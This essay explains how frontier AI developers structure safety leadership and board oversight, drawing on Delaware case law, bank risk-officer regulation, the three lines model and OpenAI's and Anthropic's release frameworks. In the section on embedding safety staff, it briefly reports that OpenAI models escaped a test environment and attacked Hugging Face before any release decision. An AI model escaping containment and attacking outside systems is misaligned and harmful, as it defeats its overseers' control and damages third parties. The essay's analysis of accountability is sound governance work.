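# How AI developers organise their safety leadership and policy advocacy, and who holds them to account

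## Executives, boards and owners in an ordinary company and in an AI developer

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and they tell governments how the law should treat companies like their own. These two jobs have few close parallels in other industries, but the leaders do them within an ordinary corporate structure of shareholders, directors and executives, which determines who can overrule a chief executive and who can sue. Most of these companies are governed by the corporate law of Delaware, the US state where a large share of American corporations are incorporated.

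### The ordinary chain of command

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote for each share. The directors form the board, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and every other executive answers to the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove any director without giving a reason. A company's charter can alter this, for example by letting one special class of shares elect some of the directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without giving a reason. Anthropic has built much of its governance on that provision.

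The statute contains very little about executives. The bylaws or the board set officers' titles and duties, so the statute doesn't fix what a chief executive may decide alone. It also doesn't require a safety chief, the executive accountable for severe risks from a developer's models. The nearest counterpart in an ordinary company is a bank's chief risk officer. A board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee of directors.

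The law requires the board to authorise only the largest steps. Allen's opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) gives the examples of mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Launching a new product is not ordinarily one of these steps. Unless a developer sets itself a different rule, management decides whether to release a model, and the board may hear of it afterwards.

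### What directors and officers owe

Directors and officers are fiduciaries, people who manage something on behalf of others. They owe the corporation and its shareholders a legal duty of care (to inform themselves and deliberate before they act) and a legal duty of loyalty (to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves). They don't owe these duties to the public, so a member of the public whom the company injures has to rely on other law.

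Courts seldom find a breach of duty in a decision that a board actually made. Under the business judgment rule, a judge reviews how the directors reached the decision, not its merits. Allen wrote that a judge may think a decision stupid or even egregious and still find no liability, provided that the directors followed a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company. A shareholder lawsuit is therefore unlikely to succeed against a board that reads the test results on a dangerous model, discusses them and approves the release, so long as the board breaks no law and has no conflict of interest.

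Directors' failure to monitor their company is a separate matter, and the founding case is Caremark. Caremark International was a health care company that received part of its revenue from public insurance programmes, and prosecutors charged it with paying doctors to refer patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million in total. Shareholders sued the directors to recover the money for the company. Under a 1963 Delaware ruling, directors without cause for suspicion had no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage", but Chancellor William Allen read that ruling narrowly. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise anything without timely information, so its members must try in good faith to make sure that a reporting system exists and informs them of both legal problems and business results.

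Allen then made liability very hard to establish. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt at a reporting system, would show bad faith. Caremark had audits, an ethics committee and a confidential hotline. Allen thought the claims against its directors extremely weak, and approved a settlement that gave the company little beyond promises of closer supervision.

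Strine's opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) describes a failure large enough to meet that test. Blue Bell Creameries made almost nothing but ice cream. According to the complaint, inspectors had found dripping condensation and poor hygiene at its plants since 2009, and ten tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, came back positive in 2014. Managers knew of the problem, but the board did not discuss it until February 2015, two days after the company began a limited recall. Three people died in the outbreak. Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety, no regular place for it on the board's agenda and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

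The directors argued that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and worked under government inspection. The court said this showed only that managers followed routine requirements, not that the board monitored safety. It called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold one kind of food, and said a board that makes no effort to stay informed about such a risk has not acted in good faith. The ruling only allowed the shareholder to go on to gather evidence for his claim.

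Like Blue Bell, an AI developer depends on one kind of product, so it would be hard to argue that a severe risk from that product is not central to its business. But Allen framed liability around losses from breaking the law, and Blue Bell was subject to detailed food regulations. Where no statute forbids releasing a dangerous model, a shareholder has weaker grounds for a claim. Laws on frontier AI may therefore affect boards well beyond the fines they impose, by giving shareholders a basis for such claims.

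Laster's ruling in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers, each within their own area of responsibility. The defendant, David Fairhurst, ran human resources at McDonald's, and shareholders alleged that he had let a culture of sexual harassment grow and had taken part in it. An officer must make a good-faith effort to find out what is happening in the area they run, and must deal with warning signs or report them upward. An officer who receives a credible report of law-breaking elsewhere in the company cannot ignore it because it falls outside their area. Officers, too, breach the duty only if they act in bad faith, which requires more than carelessness.

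On this reasoning, a safety chief who learned that a model was dangerous and deliberately kept quiet would face a real risk of liability, but one who reported the danger and was overruled would probably have fulfilled the duty.

### Why shareholders rarely win

An oversight suit is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder brings a claim that belongs to the company and any damages go to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, so the shareholder must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile because too many directors could not judge the matter impartially.

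A single director can decide the outcome of the count. In the Blue Bell case, the plaintiff needed eight compromised directors for his claim against the managers, and the lower court found only seven. He won on appeal because an eighth, W.J. Rankin, owed his whole career to the chief executive's family. In the McDonald's case, Laster found no valid claim against the directors, which removed the plaintiffs' only reason for calling them partial. His *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* (2023) therefore dismissed the claim against Fairhurst too, five weeks after the ruling that had made it famous. The duty of officers is still good law in his court, but the case never produced a judgment against an officer.

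A plaintiff who gets past the board must then plead specific facts from which a judge can infer that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt at a reporting system or by consciously ignoring the one they had. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and he defended the difficulty by arguing that capable people would otherwise refuse to join boards. Strine explained that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that the company had a relevant committee, a reporting routine or an outside auditor. Delaware judges dismissed oversight claims against the directors of General Motors, whose customers had died, and of Citigroup, which had lost billions on subprime mortgages. Plaintiffs cannot win by arguing that the system should have been better, because the court is assessing whether the board tried.

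A developer with a safety committee on its board, regular reports and outside testers therefore has most of what it needs to defeat such a claim, whether or not these measures work. Anthropic has such a committee, with two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Directors may also rely in good faith on what officers tell them. Blue Bell's managers told their board about a good audit but not about the bad tests. If managers at an AI developer filtered information in the same way, its directors would not know about the problems and, if they had no reason for suspicion, would be fairly safe legally.

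### What a public benefit corporation changes

Unlike ordinary companies, OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* summarises Anthropic's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

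The statute does not let outsiders sue directors over the company's public purpose. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance that purpose against other interests, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. KSL expects Anthropic to be valued at $1.5 trillion at its planned listing. At that valuation, listing would lower the threshold from about $30 billion in shares to $2 million. Very few holders could assemble the larger stake, while thousands of funds and many individuals could find $2 million.

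The legal test is lenient for a director who is sued. The decision must have been informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict. The statute also does not rank the three interests, so directors may put safety first but do not have to. Under the same test, a board may hold back a lucrative model to protect people outside the company, without having to argue that shareholders will eventually profit, or release it for the revenue.

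A public benefit corporation (PBC) can set stricter rules in its charter. The charter may treat a failure to balance competing interests as bad faith, which could expose directors to damages. It may also require outside certification or a public report on the company's progress. By default, a PBC must report on its purpose only to its shareholders, once every two years.

### When the makers call the product dangerous

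Frontier developers say their models might kill people who do not use them, whereas Blue Bell never made such a claim about its ice cream. According to KSL's summary, Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, nearly all of whom would be neither its customers nor its shareholders.

The ordinary chain of command is poorly suited to a risk like this. Owners have good reason to watch for harm that could bring the company fines, lawsuits or lost sales, but much less reason to watch for harm that affects only outsiders. After a catastrophe, there might be no company left to sue. Even milder harms can take years to correct. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, having long resisted shareholders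 who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings.

Leaders of these companies therefore claim to answer to a mission as well as to owners. In its prospectus, the document that offers its shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. It also presents its seven co-founders as stewards of the mission. The claim has force only where someone with power, such as a vote or the right to dismiss leaders, acts on it.

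One can also doubt how much these leaders would give up for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, finds that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. He may be right about the tone, but companies write a prospectus to sell shares and limit their liability, so it is weak evidence of what their leaders would do under pressure.

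AI developers usually make their mission more definite through a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what must be in place before work continues. A typical framework names a few kinds of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, sets a capability threshold for each, and ties each threshold to tests and safeguards. The company writes the framework and can change it unless a law or contract provides otherwise.

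| Developer | Legal form | Who holds control | Safety framework, with year and name at first publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Preparedness Framework (2023) |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Seven co-founders, and a trust that elects most of the board | Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet, where founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a majority of the votes | Frontier Safety Framework (2024) |
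| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, through a majority of the votes | Frontier AI Framework (2025) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed corporation | Elon Musk | Risk Management Framework (2025) |

Ordinary investors cannot outvote the people in charge at any of the five companies. According to *Anthropic IPO* in Financial Express, investors who buy Anthropic's shares on the market will together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, and the co-founders will have 50.1%. Those investors will also have no say over the board seats that the trust fills. Owners' power to replace the board, the first link in the ordinary chain of accountability, is therefore weak at all five, whether they are PBCs or conventional corporations. Each company depends heavily on the character of a few people, or on whatever other checks those people have agreed to.

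### Safety leadership and policy advocacy

Safety leadership is the work of finding out how dangerous a model is, deciding what to do about it and answering for the result. Policy advocacy covers a company's lobbying, public arguments, political spending and positions on legislation. In most industries these are separate jobs. A compliance officer tries to prevent harm, a government affairs office tries to win favourable rules, and the two may have little contact except through the chief executive.

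At a frontier developer, safety work and policy advocacy depend on the same facts. The safety staff's findings about a model are some of the best evidence a legislature could have on whether to regulate it, and the company largely controls how much of that evidence it shares. A developer may oppose a bill by arguing that its own safety framework is sufficient, but that argument fails if the company relaxes the framework under commercial pressure.

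A developer's safety policy can also depend on its advocacy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to pace its progress. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company will admit embedded assessors (outside researchers who work inside a developer and report publicly) on its own, but treats the rest of the plan as worthless unless the whole industry joins in. If that reading is right, an important part of Anthropic's safety policy will take effect only if its advocacy succeeds, so anyone judging the policy also needs to look at the advocacy.

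## Appointing a safety chief and giving the post authority

Delaware law does not require a company to have a safety chief, so whoever creates the post decides how much power it has. That person is usually the chief executive, whom the safety chief may later have to contradict. The safety chief's authority depends on whom they report to, whether they can block decisions or only advise on them, and whether they control their own staff and computing power. It also depends on who can dismiss them and how the company pays them.

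### The terms of the appointment

A safety chief who reports only to the chief executive has one person to convince. If the chief executive disagrees, the directors may never find out. A second reporting line, to a board committee, gives the safety chief a way to tell them. However, a chief executive who sees the safety chief as the board's informant may stop inviting them to early discussions, when problems are still easy to fix. A company can also place the post lower down, under the head of research. The safety chief then hears about a new model early, from the people building it, but works for the person whose models they have to judge.

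A safety chief's power to block a release matters most when people cannot agree. A chief who must sign off on the release can hold it until someone persuades them, while one who only advises has to persuade someone else to stop it. A company can still let the chief executive or the board override a refusal, but an override at least leaves a record of who accepted the risk. But a safety chief with blocking power can be wrong, and one who expects to be overridden may sign anyway to save goodwill for the next dispute.

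Safety work also needs a lot of computing power. Staff have to test a model on thousands of attempts at dangerous tasks, and sometimes train it further to find the limits of its abilities, while product teams want the same chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI's management could enforce the promise. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he left that month that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

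A chief executive can weaken a safety chief without firing them, by dissolving their team, moving half the team's work elsewhere or putting a new manager above them. A rule that protects only against dismissal does not cover any of these actions.

Paying a safety chief partly in equity can create a conflict of interest. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the executive in charge of assessing catastrophic risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity. Shares in an AI company tend to gain value when it launches a successful model, so an executive who holds them could lose money by delaying a launch. But a company that offered no equity would struggle to hire anyone good, since rivals offer plenty. Dan Hendrycks, who became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023, took a symbolic salary of one dollar and no equity. That removed the financial conflict, but an outside adviser doesn't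 manage staff or approve releases.

### What regulators require of banks

Banks had the same difficulty before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Risk managers could object to a profitable trade, but the people making the profits usually outranked them. After the crisis, regulators began to set some of the terms of the risk chief's job.

The main American rule is part of the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, adopted in 2014. Its fullest version covers bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $100 billion in assets. Each must appoint a chief risk officer who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The officer reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. An independent director chairs that committee, which must meet and receive the officer's reports at least once a quarter. The officer oversees the limits on how much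 risk the whole company may take, checks that business units keep to them, and tells the committee about weaknesses and emerging risks. The company must also keep the officer's pay consistent with an objective assessment of those risks.

The Fed's rule doesn't specify who may dismiss the officer. Guidelines for large banks issued the same year by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, required the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and annual pay of the head of risk. European Union law has also required board approval for removal since 2013. The officer's authority comes from limits that the board approves in advance and that traders need permission to exceed. None of these rules gives the officer a veto over every deal.

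Research on the financial crisis suggests that such terms matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) found that shareholders lost less at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, 2013) found that American bank holding companies with stronger risk functions before the crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. It measured strength partly by whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Neither study can rule out that cautious banks tend to appoint strong risk officers, and that their caution explains the better results.

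A rule creating a post also has no effect while the post is vacant. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although federal rules required one, and it failed in March 2023.

Britain went further by making individual executives answer to regulators. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016, a bank needs the regulators' approval to appoint anyone to certain senior posts, including chief risk officer. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map showing who is responsible for what. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, provided they show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. This is much easier to prove than the bad faith that Delaware's courts require.

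The Prudential Regulation Authority used this regime in 2023 to fine Carlos Abarca £81,620. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many customers out. The regulator found that he had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the system. It did not accuse him of dishonesty. Under such a regime, an AI developer's safety chief who accepted weak test results from a contractor could face a similar penalty, and so would have a strong personal reason to ask for better ones.

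Personal liability can also backfire by driving good candidates away or leading the safety chief to produce paperwork that does little more than prove diligence. It is also unfair to hold safety chiefs liable for problems they lack the power to fix, so liability makes sense only if the post comes with the budget and authority described above.

The comparison with banks is limited because AI risks are harder to measure. A bank can express much of its risk in money and check its models against decades of loan losses. An AI developer relies on tests of dangerous capabilities, whose results depend on how hard the testers try and on whether the model behaves as it would outside the test. A chief executive can therefore dispute a safety chief's judgement more easily than a bank's chief executive can dispute a breach of a trading limit. If anything, this is a reason to give the safety chief more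 protection than a bank's risk officer has.

### Three lines between a model and the board

Bankers and auditors call the wider arrangement around a risk officer the three lines model, or the three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, popularised it in a 2013 paper and revised it in 2020. The first line is the business units, which take risks to earn money and are responsible for managing those risks. The second is the risk function, which sets standards, monitors the business units and challenges their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. It reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, so that the executives it examines cannot suppress its findings.

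*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), by Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how AI companies could use the three lines model. Research and product teams would form the first line. A risk team, with legal and compliance staff, would form the second, and an internal audit team the third. Schuett expects that this would help a company find risks that nobody currently covers, make its risk practices work better, and give its board a source of information other than management. Many of the banks that failed in the financial crisis had formally adopted the model, and Schuett acknowledges that there is little good evidence on how well it works in the industries that already use it.

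Schuett developed the idea of internal audit as the third line of defence in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors would check whether the company follows its own safety framework, whether its model tests could detect what they are meant to detect, and whether the board has an accurate picture of the results. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers, but they would not repeat the model tests. He acknowledges that audit slows work down, that management can capture the auditors, and that few people know enough about AI to notice a bad practice.

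The boundary between the first and second lines is the hardest part to transfer. In a bank, traders and the people who measure risk do different work. At an AI developer, safety researchers often build the product. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, write the software that monitors it and design the tests it must pass. Someone who has spent six months building a safeguard belongs to the first line, whatever their job title, and should not be the only person to judge whether it works. A developer that takes this division seriously therefore needs separate safety staff to build safeguards and to check them, and the checkers must be skilled enough for the builders to respect them.

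The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopts much of this thinking. Developers that sign it promise to assign separate responsibility for risk ownership, monitoring, independent assurance and board oversight. They also promise to give each role adequate staff, money, information and computing power.

### The posts at six developers

Anthropic has described its post in the most detail. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive must both approve decisions to train or release a model, so on paper the officer can block either step. The officer also reviews major contracts, checks whether the safety work has enough resources, receives reports of non-compliance and tells the board about serious cases. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer,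 took over the post that month from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

A chief executive would find it hard to push a co-founder out of the job, because the co-founders hold a voting majority. But a chief science officer shares responsibility for the research that the Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge, and a bank regulator would not accept a head of trading as chief risk officer. Anthropic can also rewrite the post. It replaced the 2024 policy with a new version in February 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to governance and review. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of part of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch errors but cannot replace an independent person who is free to disagree.

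The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board is the natural place for a second reporting line. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to the Reuters report *Who controls powerful AI?*, carried by The Standard. Neither is an Anthropic executive, and Narasimhan runs a company that must prove its products safe before selling them. That experience is the closest equivalent to the risk expertise the Fed requires on a bank's risk committee.

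In July 2026, OpenAI placed its head of safety, Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. Jain is one participant in a longer review process. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations to management, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release.

Google DeepMind relies on councils. It said in April 2025 that its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from highly capable systems, while a separate Responsibility and Safety Council reviews its research and products. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, such bodies approve the response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. A council can bring in more kinds of expertise than one executive, but it also makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible, the problem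 the British regime was meant to solve.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework gives release decisions to a leadership team, which can also order more tests or require more safeguards. Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, a post long held by Natasha Crampton. Its 2025 framework puts safety work under internal audit and board oversight. This gives Microsoft at least a basic third line of defence, probably because, as a large listed company, it already had internal auditors. xAI's 2025 framework provides for "risk owners", employees who are each responsible for reducing a particular risk.

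| Developer | Post or body | Stated power | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Under the 2024 policy, approved training and releases together with the chief executive | Who can dismiss the officer |
| OpenAI | Head of safety, under the vice president of research and safety | Directs research leads for cyber, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement | Whether the holder can block a release alone |
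| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council, and Responsibility and Safety Council | Approve the response to a dangerous capability | How the councils settle disagreements |
| Meta | A leadership team | Approves releases or demands more work | Its members, and whether a safety executive must agree |
| Microsoft | Chief responsible AI officer | Runs the responsible AI programme, subject to internal audit | Whether the holder can block a release alone |
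| xAI | Risk owners | Reduce the risks assigned to them | Their names and rank, and whether they can stop a release |

Some of these gaps may exist only because a company is reluctant to publish an organisation chart. But without the missing facts, a regulator or an investor cannot tell a strong post from a weak one.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models and design ways to contain them. In the summer of 2026 the company and the Financial Times gave conflicting accounts of whether the team still existed.

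The changes began in July, when OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), Johannes Heidecke left after the merger. He had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his work included the tests for dangerous capabilities. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, who until then had led work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now moved its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years.

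The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. A Hindi article by ETV Bharat (2026) on the same report adds that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic only in February, had moved to safety work on AI that can improve itself.

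OpenAI rejected the report. A spokesperson told both ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) and The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

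The two accounts are closer than they look, since, as Constantin notes, nobody disputes that the work is divided by subject. They differ on whether the people doing it still form a team. In its statement, OpenAI says the subject leads report to Jain and names no head of preparedness between them. If Scandinaro now covers only self-improvement, the team has probably lost its own leader, whether or not it has kept its name. OpenAI could refute that inference by naming a successor.

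Constantin's original article said that no single team now had an overview. OpenAI's reply partly answers this complaint, since Jain is supposed to have that overview. But she was reporting to an executive who is also responsible for research, and she has many other duties, whereas a head of preparedness had only one job.

#### The case for a separate team

People whose success depends on finishing a model find reasons to think it is safe, even when they are honest. They have spent months on it, their colleagues are waiting, and the evidence of danger is nearly always ambiguous. A separate safety team has less to lose from a delay. Its members can also specialise in attacking models, and a manager cannot quietly reassign them to a product launch that is behind schedule.

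A single team can also see how risks combine. A model might be moderately good at hacking and moderately good at planning long projects without reaching the danger threshold for either. Together, the two skills could let it break into a system and stay there, even though separate subject leads may each correctly report that the model is below their own threshold.

A refusal from a separate team is also easier to see. When its head objects, the objection is recorded in a document under their name, which the board can request. An objection inside a research group may go no further than a conversation between two people who share a manager.

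#### The case for safety staff inside model development

Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, 2026, quoting Wired). He therefore wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Staff who are present during training can change what the model learns, while a team that first sees it shortly before launch can only approve it, delay it or ask for a patch.

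The events of that July support him in one respect. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, before anyone had decided to release them, so a gatekeeper at the point of release would have acted too late. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. It also says training should take place without live internet access. Staff need close knowledge of the training systems to make such controls work.

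Separating a safety team can also isolate it. Superalignment had its own leaders and mission, but it could not get the computing power it had been publicly promised. Critics who never see researchers' work also have trouble understanding it, so researchers tend to ignore them.

Banks combine these arrangements, with risk controls on the trading floor and a chief risk officer outside it, for reasons set out in the three lines model. Chen makes a good case for strengthening the first line but does not show that a company can manage without a second. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group comes closest to that second line. However, in its November account the company says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves management wide discretion over whether to consult it.

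OpenAI paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, later in 2026, so its safety staff, or someone above them, could still stop work after the merger. But those decisions came after a public attack, when almost everyone at the company had a reason to agree. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if only the safety staff saw a danger.

#### The record of earlier teams

OpenAI dissolved three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. The first was Superalignment, which closed when both its leaders left. AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, closed in October 2024 as its head, Miles Brundage, left. Mission Alignment closed in February 2026. OpenAI moved its members to other roles and made its former leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist" (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). By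 August, Achiam and the company's ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, had both left. David Robinson, the safety transparency lead, left in the autumn and called the company's safety culture broken (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*).

The Preparedness team had trouble keeping a leader even before the dispute. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to another research job in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role by April 2025. A spokesperson said that month that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the Safety Advisory Group for two months and was deciding which safeguards models needed. OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, and Scandinaro held the post for about six months.

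This record has an at least partly innocent explanation. OpenAI was growing very fast, and it also lost commercial leaders. ETV Bharat reports that its chief operating officer left, as did a chief revenue officer who had served less than a year. Reassigned staff may also have continued the same work under another manager.

Turnover does more damage in a safety post than in a sales post. A company can tell from sales figures within months whether a new revenue chief is failing, but a weak safety chief may look successful until something goes wrong. A safety chief who expects to leave within a year also has little reason to start a long fight with management. The safety teams that OpenAI dissolved had separate names and, in one case, a public budget, but management could close them without any outside body's agreement. Separation protects a safety team only if the board must approve any decision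 to close it or remove its head.

### A checklist for the post

None of the six developers has shown publicly that its safety chief passes all of these tests. An investor, regulator or candidate for the job can put them to any company:

- A published document names one person and lists the decisions that need that person's agreement.
- When the safety chief refuses, work stops until a named superior overrides the refusal in writing, and the board receives a copy.
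- The safety chief regularly meets a committee of directors without the chief executive in the room.
- Only the board can dismiss the safety chief, cut their pay or dissolve their team.
- The team has a yearly budget for staff and computing power that product managers cannot raid.
- The safety chief's bonus does not depend on launches or sales, and their shares pay out over several years.
- Someone other than the safety chief runs the research that the safety chief judges.
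- The company can point to a model that it delayed or changed because the safety chief objected.

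## Deciding whether to train or release a model

A release decision is the formal choice to make a model available to the company's own staff or to customers. In most safety frameworks, staff first test the model for dangerous capabilities and write up the results. Reviewers check that work, and then an executive or a committee decides. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that nine set capability thresholds, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies differ in who has to agree before work continues and in how easily the company can relax its own rules.

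### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold would make known kinds of severe harm significantly more likely, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards are good enough. A model at the Critical threshold could cause severe harm in unprecedented ways, so OpenAI promises to have good enough safeguards during development as well.

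OpenAI's staff begin by running automated tests on every model that might cross a threshold. They decide beforehand which scores would suggest that it has. They test a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try the same. The results go into a Capabilities Report. The 2023 version of the framework assigned this work to the Preparedness team. The current version doesn't name a team, so breaking up the Preparedness team would not have violated it.

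The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG weighs all the evidence to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, so a high score alone isn't enough. It can also ask for slower and more expensive work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each one, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

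OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The framework sets no qualifications for the designated person, who could be the head of a product team. Management also appoints the chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without consulting the group. OpenAI states that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The SAG's main protection is that OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

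The board's safety committee, the SSC, can review these decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse them. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also promises to publish its safeguards. It may redact these disclosures. It brings in outside testers only if suitable ones are available and it decides that a model needs deeper testing.

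### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July relies on a Risk Report that the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models and its riskiest internal ones. Because the report doesn't accompany every release, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The company has 30 days to publish the analysis for an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

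Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks outside experts for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the report and the internal criticism, and together decide whether the assessment is adequate and which models to train or release. Anthropic's policy has no rule for settling a disagreement between them, while OpenAI requires only one person's approval.

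Anthropic normally informs its board only after the decision, along with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which elects most of the directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This is a stronger check than anything in OpenAI's framework, but the people it constrains also decide when it applies, so an executive can avoid a board vote by describing the argument about competitors as a minor consideration.

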